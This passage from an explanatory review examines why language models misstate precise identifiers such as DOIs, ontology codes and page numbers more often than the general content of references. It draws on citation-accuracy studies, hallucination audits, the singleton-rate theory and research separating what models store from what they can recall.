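| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |

For famous papers, the models got nine out of ten DOIs right. For rarely cited papers, accuracy was 10 points lower on the year, 17 points lower on the DOI and 18 points lower on the pages. Popularity also had a large effect on accuracy for GO and billing codes. Here, though, the models had a search engine, and popular papers are easier to find online as well as easier to remember. The recent papers were hard partly because search engines and databases did not yet cover them well.

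A small part of this evidence shows what models can recall without searching. GPT-5 could search but didn't for 49 of the papers, 48 of them from the most-cited group, and still got 85.1% of their fields right. When the models did search, they often found the right paper but wrote the entry from memory instead of copying what they had found.

A model can also give a wrong DOI because it picked the wrong paper. When a model got the author or the year wrong, it usually got the journal and the DOI wrong too, with probabilities between 0.74 and 0.91. Such entries can't show whether DOIs are harder than years, since the model may have reproduced the other paper's DOI perfectly. Page numbers were more often wrong when the rest of the entry was correct, which is better evidence that a model can identify a paper and still get its numbers wrong.

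### Tests without search

In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) asked gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in publication records from memory. The model got almost none of the DOIs right. Rao and Callison-Burch quote its F1 score as 0.01. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers.

The same model filled in records of philosophers. For Kuno Fischer, it gave the right year of birth but the wrong day and month, answering 22 April 1824 when Wikidata has 23 July 1824. It also named Hegel and Kant as his influences, which is plausible for a German historian of philosophy. Under Boudourides's scoring rules, both names were errors because Wikidata lists no influences for Fischer. A strict comparison with a database can make a model's general knowledge look worse than it is.

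At least one study found no extra difficulty with DOIs. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, a 2025 comparison of ChatGPT-4 with a medical diagnosis program, found that 37.8% of DOIs (76 of 201) and 34.8% of citations (70 of 201) were correct, too small a difference to matter. A citation has several parts that can each go wrong, so it may have been the stricter test. Still, the result suggests that the DOI isn't always the weak point, because a model that can't recall a paper at all is less accurate on every field.

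### Right topic, wrong reference

Few of these studies score both gist and identifiers in the same sample. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, come closest. They had ChatGPT-5.3, with search on, describe how to treat open fractures and supply three references for each of 15 topics. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged whether each reference was accurate and whether the cited paper supported the topic.

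Of the 45 references, 11 were fully accurate, 19 pointed to a real paper but contained mistakes, and the surgeons couldn't verify the other 15 as PubMed articles. All 30 papers they could identify were relevant, but ChatGPT-5.3 got the details right for about a third of them.

The results come from a single session, and eight of the 11 accurate references were the same review article, which ChatGPT-5.3 had listed under eight topics. Relevance is also an easier standard to meet than complete accuracy, and the surgeons could judge it only for papers that existed. The result is suggestive, but the percentages are only a rough guide.

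Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that every work GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cited was at least broadly relevant to the topic, including the works that did not exist. A model can easily write a title that fits a topic because the topic supplies many of the words.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) shows how much reported hallucination rates depend on what counts as the same paper. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models without search and compared them with three databases. Each reference received a match score out of 100, with title similarity weighted at 60% and authors and year at 20% each. References scoring below 80 counted as hallucinated, which gave rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

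Of the "hallucinated" references, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these, and it found that 71 were real. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduces the hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%. The models had mostly distorted the details of real papers, and only 6% of the references that failed the stricter test resembled nothing in the databases. All ten models also did worse on recent work than on classics, as one would expect if they depend on papers that other texts mention often. Naser did not score DOIs separately.

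Invented papers can come with real DOIs. In Linardon and colleagues' study, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated references, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. Those 21 are misassigned identifiers, like most of GPT-4's wrong GO codes. Linardon and colleagues also cite an earlier test of GPT-3.5 by Mugaanyi and colleagues. In that test, the model fabricated about a quarter of its references in both the sciences and the humanities, but 61.8% of its DOIs in the sciences and 89.4% in the humanities were false.

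### Two audits of published papers

Errors like these end up in papers when authors don't check what a chatbot gives them. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central. They estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues first searched for each title in an index built from two large scholarly databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic references, such as news articles, and cleaned up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which the researchers looked for on Google Scholar. Because references can also fail to match for reasons other than hallucination, they took the unmatched rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted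 only the excess as hallucinated.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. The data end there, so the annual total relies on the assumption that the trend continued to December. Most affected papers contained only a few such references. Peer review didn't remove many of them. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85.3% of their unmatched references were still in the published version.

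Maxim Topaz and colleagues published the other audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, in papers that PubMed Central received between January 2023 and February 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

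The audits show the problem growing quickly, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated citations in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Their methods probably explain much of the difference. Topaz and colleagues flagged individual references and used AI to exclude those with only formatting discrepancies, so they may have missed many. Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, which could include references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons.

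Neither audit shows whether identifiers are harder to get right than the gist of a reference, because both depend on titles. The letter's opening, reprinted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, defines a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. A reference with the right title and another paper's DOI would pass both audits. The letter also lists paper mills and deliberate misconduct as possible causes, so some fabricated references may not have come from a language model.

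### Accuracy by type of answer

General knowledge benchmarks could show whether numbers are harder for models than names. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They classified 32.8% of the answers as dates, 24.1% as people, 15.3% as numbers and 9.9% as places, but their main results give only overall scores for each model, not separate scores for each type of answer.

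*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions and balanced the answer types, partly so that a model especially weak on dates wouldn't be marked down unfairly. It too reports only overall scores, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 55.6 out of 100.

Publishing the scores by type wouldn't fully answer the question. SimpleQA kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong, and Haas and colleagues filtered again for difficulty. If models get names right more often than dates, this filtering removes more of the name questions and hides some of the difference.

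SimpleQA Verified contains indirect evidence about near misses. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 numerical answers by how precise a correct reply had to be. They required an exact match for 89, allowed an error of about 1% for 84, and allowed about 5% for 12. The other 16 were codes or faulty entries. Adding the permitted ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 on the 1,073 questions then in the set. That is roughly 20 more correct answers, which would be about a fifth of the 96 questions that had a range.

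One model answered that 2,111,532 people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, when the true figure was 2,111,578. The original grading instructions counted the answer as wrong, and the new ones count it as right.

The original SimpleQA also includes questions about vehicle registration codes in India and the season and episode of scenes in *South Park*. No one appears to have published accuracy figures for episode numbers alone.

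### Court cases and doses

A court citation resembles a reference to a paper. *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, is cited as 347 U.S. 483, which means page 483 of volume 347 of the official reports of the US Supreme Court. The case is famous, but nobody could work out the volume and page from its name or ruling. If the pattern from research papers holds for court cases, a model should get a case's ruling right more often than its volume and page, with a larger gap for obscure cases. This is an inference, since none of the studies above tested legal citations.

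Zhao and colleagues point to reports of hallucinated material in court filings, including a *New York Times* story from April 2026 about a leading law firm. These reports show that the errors reach judges, but calculating an error rate would also require a count of the correct filings. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether such errors are more common in legal and clinical documents than in science, but they expect so because those fields have weaker systems for checking them.

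Drug doses could be easier than DOIs for a model to get right, because the usual adult dose of a common drug appears in many leaflets and is normally a round number, which is easier to guess. These advantages are much smaller for rare drugs and for doses that depend on a child's weight. Studies of references therefore don't show how often models get doses wrong.

Scoring doses is also harder than scoring DOIs. A 10% error rarely matters with ibuprofen but could with digoxin, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to a toxic one. Under the tolerances in SimpleQA Verified, 450 mg and 5,000 mg would be equally wrong for a 500 mg dose. A meaningful closed-book test would have to set a permitted error for each drug and report how far off the wrong answers were and how many were too high.

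## Why an arbitrary fact cannot be inferred from other facts

A round dose is easier to guess than a DOI because it has fewer plausible values. Information theory measures this difference in bits. If all the possible answers are equally likely, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of answers. Each bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the remaining possibilities.

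| What one has to pick | Equally likely answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 195 | 7.6 |
| A birthday (day and month) | 365 | 8.5 |
| A short ICD-10 code in use | 11,494 | 13.5 |
| A GO code in use | 43,303 | 15.4 |
| Any seven-digit number | 10,000,000 | 23.3 |

Answers are rarely equally likely, though. Someone who has never heard of the philosopher Kuno Fischer might think from his name that there is a 50% chance he was German. Learning that he was German then supplies only 1 bit, while learning his birthday still supplies the full 8.5 bits. General facts often take few bits to learn because other things one knows about a person or paper make the answer easier to guess.

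### What a pattern saves

A pattern in a code also reduces the number of bits needed to identify it. Suppose a court has taken 5,000 cases a year for 20 years. Identifying one of its 100,000 case numbers takes 16.6 bits, but only 12.3 if the number contains the year and the user mentions that year. In ICD-10, knowing the first letter would provide about 4.6 of the 13.5 bits needed to identify a code if all 25 letters had equally many codes.

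A model that has learned the journal's other DOIs needs almost no additional information to predict everything before the last seven digits of the *Frontiers in Digital Health* DOI. The four digits after "10." alone would otherwise require 13.3 bits. Even the last seven digits may not be completely random. The two DOIs from this journal end in 1495040 (2025) and 1783907 (2026), which would be consistent with the publisher numbering its articles roughly in order. If that narrowed the number to 200,000 possibilities, specifying it would still take 17.6 bits, and a guess would have a 1 in 200,000 chance of being right.

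### Arbitrary and systematic facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a theorem about errors on arbitrary facts, which nobody can guess because they don't follow from rules. The paper distinguishes them from systematic facts, such as "572 < 120523", which people can work out from rules without having seen them stated. An example of an arbitrary fact is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which someone can know only by being told.

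*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to questions and answers. It defines arbitrary facts as those where each question has a fixed set of possible answers and the one correct answer is chosen at random, with equal probability for each candidate and independently of every other question. Under this definition, a million other people's birthdays carry no information about Kuno Fischer's.

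Database codes fit the definition closely but not perfectly, because databases don't assign them at random. When Pericharla and colleagues trained a model on some GO codes, it got no better at the others, as one would expect if the codes contain no pattern the model could use.

### Estimating what the training data leaves out

If a model can't infer an arbitrary fact, the fact has to be in its training data. The error rate then depends on how often people ask about facts that the training data doesn't contain. Statisticians can estimate this from the training data alone, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

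Imagine drawing one statement at random from the training data and asking whether it would have been new to someone who had read all the others. It would have been new only if the fact appears exactly once. The share of such one-off statements is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement from the same source will contain a fact that hasn't appeared before. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate:

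*singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once / N*

Here N is the total number of statements, including repeats. Suppose the training text states birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The singleton rate is then 20%. If the other 80 million statements were all about 2 million celebrities, about nine out of ten people in the data would be singletons. The singleton rate is much lower than that because it is a share of statements, so people who are mentioned more often carry more weight.

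A model with a perfect memory would get all 20 million singletons right. Its errors would come from people whose birthdays it has never seen, and the singleton rate estimates how often those people come up.

### From checking statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model will write false answers about these people, even though it could write "I don't know" every time. Their argument compares writing an answer with an easier task, which is judging whether a given statement is valid.

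Their imaginary test is half true statements and half random false ones, and any language model can take it. For birthdays, a date counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1 in 364 (there are 364 wrong dates), and as "invalid" otherwise.

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, this classifier does no better than a coin toss. Suppose the model puts 10 of the 365 dates above the threshold. The true date is equally likely to be any of them, above or below the threshold, so the classifier wrongly rejects it 355 times out of 365. It also wrongly accepts a random false date 10 times out of 365. The average of these two error rates is one half, however many dates are above the threshold.

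Each kind of mistake in judging leads to mistakes in writing. If a false date is above the threshold, the model will sometimes write it. If the true date is below the threshold, the model gives it very little probability. A model that answers as often as its training text does must put the remaining probability somewhere, and nearly all the other dates are false. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from small corrections,

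*rate of errors in writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging*

The factor of 2 comes from the test's makeup, since only half of its statements are true. The model misjudges half of the statements about unseen people, so its error rate in writing is at least roughly the share of questions that concern them. The singleton rate estimates that share.

### The bound with its corrections

The full theorem for arbitrary facts holds with at least 99% probability, whatever the training method:

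*error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ*

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The term with N allows for an unlucky selection of facts in the training data.

The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users' questions follow the same frequencies as the training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that real models should do worse, since real training data contains mistakes and users ask unusual questions.

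With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the guaranteed error rate on birthdays depends heavily on N:

| Birthday statements in training | Term for bad luck | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |

The rule of thumb that 20% singletons means at least 20% errors is therefore accurate only for very large samples, which matters for rare codes. If a model's training data mentioned HPO codes only about as often as PubMed Central does, roughly 19,000 times in total, the term for bad luck would be 69 percentage points. The theorem would then guarantee a minimum error rate only if the singleton rate were above 69%, though the estimate behind it would still be reasonable on average.

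Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound can't be much higher, because a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and picks at random for the rest has an error rate close to the singleton rate. If a real model makes many more errors than that, something else must be causing the extra errors.

Suppose this memorizing model answers every question, and 20% of the questions concern facts that were not in its training data. If each question has two possible answers, the model guesses right on half of that 20%, so it gets 10% of all questions wrong. With five possible answers, it gets 16% wrong. The error rate is 19.95% for birthdays and just under 20% for GO codes.

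The number of bits needed to specify a fact helps explain why models do better on coarse facts than on exact ones, but it explains almost none of the difference in accuracy between exact facts. A GO code takes nearly twice as many bits to specify as a birthday, but a model that has never seen either will almost always get both wrong.

### Whether base models are calibrated

The bound is weaker for a model that is less well calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate, for example by forecasting the yearly average chance of rain every day. Similarly, a model that has learned no birthdays is calibrated if it gives every date a probability of 1 in 365.

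The δ in the theorem is a weak version of this. It measures the gap between how often real text contains answers to which the model assigns a probability above a threshold (1 in 364 for birthdays) and how often the model's own output does. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining should make δ small. If the model produces these answers more often than they occur in real text, scaling all their probabilities down a little would improve its predictions. If it produces them less often, scaling the probabilities up would help. Pretraining adjusts the model to predict better, so it should remove any such gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

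Some direct evidence supports this. OpenAI's 2023 tests of GPT-4 found that the base model, which had only been pretrained, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions when answers are grouped by meaning, although it tested only four datasets and one type of calibration. Neither result is about database codes.

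### Experiments with singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. ("Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's name for a singleton.)

The first experiments used bigram models, which choose each item by looking only at the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 such lists and then generated 10,000 new ones. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false lists rose from about 0 to about 50%.

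A slope of one half is consistent with the bound because these models became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose. At a singleton rate of 100%, an error rate of 50% is possible only if miscalibration is at least about 50 points. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the relationship more strongly than it supports the one-to-one rule.

Miao and Kearns then broke the model's calibration without changing the singleton rate. They counted some training examples twice, which made the model overconfident about those facts. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the error rate in some cases. Counting every example twice had no effect because it left the proportions unchanged.

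They repeated the test by fine-tuning four small transformers (two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, both from 2019) on 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth dates, home towns and employers. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster and made fewer errors. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut the smaller T5's false statements by about 40%.

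The intervention did not always work this well. On both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to current chatbots, repeating examples at the end of training increased errors. Repeating them at the start reduced errors by 8 to 10%. Doing both had little or no effect on any of the models.

The 40% reduction applies to biographies that the model wrote freely. Miao and Kearns also measured how often it completed a sentence such as "[Name]'s birthday is" incorrectly. That error rate dipped slightly after the intervention and then levelled off, while ordinary training continued to lower it slowly. The model most likely made fewer false statements in the biographies because it wrote more often about the facts it had learned best. This doesn't help a user who asks for the DOI of a particular paper, because the model can't switch to a paper whose DOI it has learned better.

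Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. They asked whether a model could avoid false statements by giving up calibration, using Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where there are no questions and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They prove that in this setting, a model that produces statements outside its training data will, with high probability, produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing such statements.

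### What this means for identifiers

The bound applies to any arbitrary fact, whether a birthday or a DOI. It predicts more errors on identifiers than on general facts only if identifiers are more arbitrary or are missing from the training data more often. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the theory in *Nature*, similarly compares birthdays with capital cities. Models rarely get capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data.

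Both conditions very likely hold for HPO codes and HGNC numbers, which are arbitrary and rare in print. But nobody seems to have published a singleton rate for any kind of identifier. Hier and colleagues counted how often the codes of 18,988 HPO terms and 4,023 GO terms appear in PubMed Central. Counts like these would give a rough estimate of the rate, but they would miss database pages and other sources in the training data. Developers also remove duplicate pages before training, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

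The singleton rate might even be fairly low, because a few popular codes account for many of the mentions. It would then predict few errors for users who mostly ask about popular codes, and many more for a test that samples all codes evenly. Soroush and colleagues found a similar difference for medical billing codes, where GPT-4 scored much higher when the sample favoured codes that hospitals use often.

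The theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent references to papers. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons. They suggest that limited space in the model's parameters may be to blame instead. Their argument is about whole references, especially titles. DOIs appear less often than titles, so more of them could be singletons, but this is a guess until someone counts them.

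The theorem assumes that all candidates are equally likely, so it also doesn't cover partly predictable codes. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extend the theory to unseen statements that are plausible but not certain given the training data. They fine-tuned models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models whose training data had more singletons found more of the correct answers. In their analysis, a model that guesses among statements with a 50% chance of being true gives one right answer for every wrong one. A guess at a rare gene symbol might have similar odds. For an unseen GO code, the same formula gives one right answer for every 43,302 wrong ones.

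A model can also abstain without contradicting the theorem. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes a false statement, but it is badly calibrated, because "I don't know" appears far more often in its output than in real text. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Pretraining alone won't produce such a model, since few web pages discuss a paper and then say that the author doesn't know its DOI. Post-training could, although Kalai and colleagues argue that common ways of grading models reward guessing.

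Finally, the bound is a minimum, and models often make many more errors than it requires. The model that Pericharla and colleagues fine-tuned had seen each of its GO codes 100 times. None of the codes were singletons or unseen, so the theory gives no reason to expect errors, yet the model still got more than half of the codes wrong.

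## Whether the code is stored, and whether it can be retrieved

Training may not have stored the GO codes in the parameters of the Llama model that missed more than half of them after 100 repetitions, or it may have stored them in a form that the model couldn't retrieve when asked the question. A fact is encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like its training text. Recall is harder because the model has to produce an encoded fact in answer to a question that is worded differently or asked from another direction. A larger model or more training text might help if the codes weren't encoded, but if the model only failed to recall them, a better prompt or more reasoning before it answers might be enough.

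### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training small models on up to 20 million invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Because the details are random, a model can't work out one from another, and the amount of information can be calculated exactly. It comes to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

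They then checked how much probability the trained model gave to each true detail. In simplified form, the information learned about one detail is

*bits learned = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(1 / probability given to the true value)*

There were 200 possible birth cities. A model that gives the right one a probability of 1 has learned all 7.6 bits, one that gives it a probability of one half has learned 6.6, and one that gives every city the same probability has learned nothing. Adding up the bits and dividing by the number of parameters gives the model's capacity in bits per parameter.

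This came to about 2 bits per parameter when training showed each fact 1,000 times, and no model got above 2.3. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Other methods give somewhat different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), by a different Li, cites an estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter by Morris and colleagues (2025).

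Allen-Zhu and Li also replaced the biographies with random strings labelled "ID 1", "ID 2" and so on, varying their length and the number of possible values. The capacity was again about 2 bits per parameter, so storing a random code takes about as many parameters per bit as storing a birth city.

Llama 3.1 8B clearly has room for the GO codes, yet it got 1.0% of them right before fine-tuning. Storing all 43,303 as arbitrary seven-digit numbers takes about a million bits, or half a million parameters, which is less than 0.01% of the model. DOIs need more room. If 100 million papers each had seven unpredictable digits, the digits alone would take up about 1.2 billion parameters, which is 15% of the 8B model but only 0.3% of Llama 3.1 405B.

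### What repetition does

A model is more likely to store facts that it sees often in training. When Allen-Zhu and Li showed a model each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, its capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Every appearance of a fact counts toward these totals, so a well-known fact can reach 1,000 in a single pass through a large collection of web pages.

They also tested training text made up mostly of facts that rarely recur. One eighth of the text described people whose details appeared 100 times each. The rest described 100 million other people, who each appeared at most 0.2 times on average. The models learned almost nothing about the larger group, and their capacity for facts about the smaller group fell by a factor of 20. When the facts about the smaller group appeared 300 times each, capacity fell by only a factor of 3. It did not fall when the rest of the text instead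 repeated facts about the same 1,000 people.

Rare codes are like the facts about those 100 million people. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial number of a random product as an example of information that may not be useful for a model to learn. Their models had at most half a billion parameters, though, so we can't infer from these experiments how many repetitions a frontier model needs.

Varied wording matters as well as repetition. In one version of the data, each person's biography always used the same six sentences. The models stored almost as much as before, but an earlier study by the same researchers found that models can continue text learned this way but can answer almost none of the questions about it. When the biographies were worded in many different ways, the models could answer. The researchers tested this by fine-tuning a model on questions about half of the people and then asking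 it about the other half.

Codes probably appear too rarely, perhaps only once, and in too few wordings. A hundred articles might discuss a well-known paper, each describing its argument in different words, while only a few print its DOI, always at the end of a reference. GO and HPO codes often appear in database records with a fixed layout. This is an inference from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on biographies. They wrote their random IDs in a single sentence template, and the question test they describe did not use those IDs.

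Some evidence comes from real facts. Li asked models for the names of museums, bridges, journals and similar things, and for the years they were founded or opened. The table groups the questions by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover their subject.

| Wikipedia editions | Questions | Name correct | Year correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 126 | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| 6–15 | 127 | 61.4% | 53.3% |
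| 16 or more | 39 | 72.8% | 47.3% |

The gap between names and years grows from 4 points to 25.5. Li's explanation is that every mention of a famous bridge repeats its name, but few give its opening year. Fame therefore helps a model learn the name much more than the year. The last row has only 39 questions, and the fall in year accuracy may reflect a different mix of bridges and museums. Still, fame probably helps a model learn a paper's DOI even less than it helps with a year, since even fewer mentions include the DOI.

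### Bigger models reach rarer facts

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tried to capture the effects of model size and repetition in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics, ranging from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked 8,913 references field by field, and another model judged whether each was relevant. For 16 models of known size, the resulting quality scores roughly followed

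*quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)*

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation.

Increasing a model's parameters tenfold helps as much as a topic having about 1,650 times as many papers. The number of papers has a weak effect partly because extra papers mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones. For example, a field with a million papers also has about a million DOIs to learn.

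The formula suggests that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to learn rare facts. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on both. Their rounded coefficients give a figure closer to 33 trillion, but both figures far exceed the size of any model they tested.

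The errors also changed with model size. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, eight of them to Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Mid-sized models often named a real paper but got some of its details wrong. Larger models could recall less-cited papers. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version.

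The prompt didn't ask for DOIs, so these results measure whole references, not codes. One of the researchers co-founded the checking service. The others tested it against human reviewers, who agreed with it on 94.4% of ratings.

Smith and colleagues suggest that networks store more facts than they have separate directions for. The facts overlap, so retrieving one also brings up interference from others, and the signal for a rare fact may be too weak to distinguish from that interference. Their data fit this explanation but don't establish it. If it is right, there is no sharp line between a code that is missing and one that is stored but can't be retrieved.

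Newer training methods don't seem to have reduced the number of parameters a model needs to store facts. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no detectable improvement in factual recall over time among models of the same size. Models with ten times as many parameters scored about 16 percentage points higher. Models of a given size have, however, improved quickly on reasoning tests.

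### Facts that models store but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with several questions about each fact, and found that the best models had stored almost all of them. The evidence above suggests nearly the opposite, that storage is the main obstacle.

One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. They also gave it the same passage followed by a question. They collected eight answers to each prompt and counted the fact as encoded if most of the gradable answers to either prompt were right.

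To test recall, the researchers removed the passage and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist in different words, and two asked for the band that Paterson formed. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually got all four right. They asked the questions with and without thinking, the text a model writes to itself before it answers.

| | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
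|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26 to 34% of them. Within the Gemma family, larger models encoded far more facts, but they also had more encoded facts that they couldn't recall.

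Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. If a model had a 93% chance of passing each test independently, it would encode 99.5% of facts and know only 75%. Results on questions about the same fact aren't independent, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

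Someone who wants a DOI usually asks in only one direction, from the paper to the code. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so the failure rate for this user would be about 17%, roughly half the rate under the stricter definition. That is still high for facts the model can complete when given the original passage.

Popularity had a much larger effect on recall than on encoding. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 5 points. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the unpopular ones, a gap of 21 points. The model had therefore usually stored the unpopular facts it failed to recall, although earlier researchers had generally taken errors on rare facts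 as a sign that the model had never stored them.

The models' accuracy did not differ detectably between natural questions and questions that closely followed the Wikipedia text. The models had probably seen the facts in varied forms, since facts on Wikipedia usually also appear elsewhere on the web, worded differently. That would explain why the result differs from the one for the fixed biographies, which models could continue but not use to answer questions.

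### The reversal curse

Nearly all of these models also recalled facts less often when asked in reverse. This effect, called the reversal curse, probably explains why GPT-4o couldn't name any HPO terms from their codes. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse.

The difference disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 did better on the reverse questions in this format, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but failed to recall it in one.

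However, a simpler explanation is that the model starts from the answer options. A multiple-choice question that asks for Paterson's band includes "Love and Money" as an option, so a model that can only get from the band to the bassist could check which option leads to Paterson. Success on these questions therefore shows that the model has stored the link, but not that it has stored it in both directions.

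The same method could work with codes. A model that can't name the term for HP:0001337 might still pick "tremor" from a list, because seeing "tremor" helps it recall the code. But a user who has only the code doesn't have such a list.

### What thinking adds

In the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues classed as encoded but not directly known. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts the models hadn't encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking narrowed the gap in recall between popular and unpopular facts from 21 points to 12.5. For GPT-5, it nearly closed the gap between direct and reverse questions, from 9 points to 2.

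It is odd that thinking helps with a question like who played bass in Love and Money, because there is nothing to reason about. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments designed to find out why it helps.

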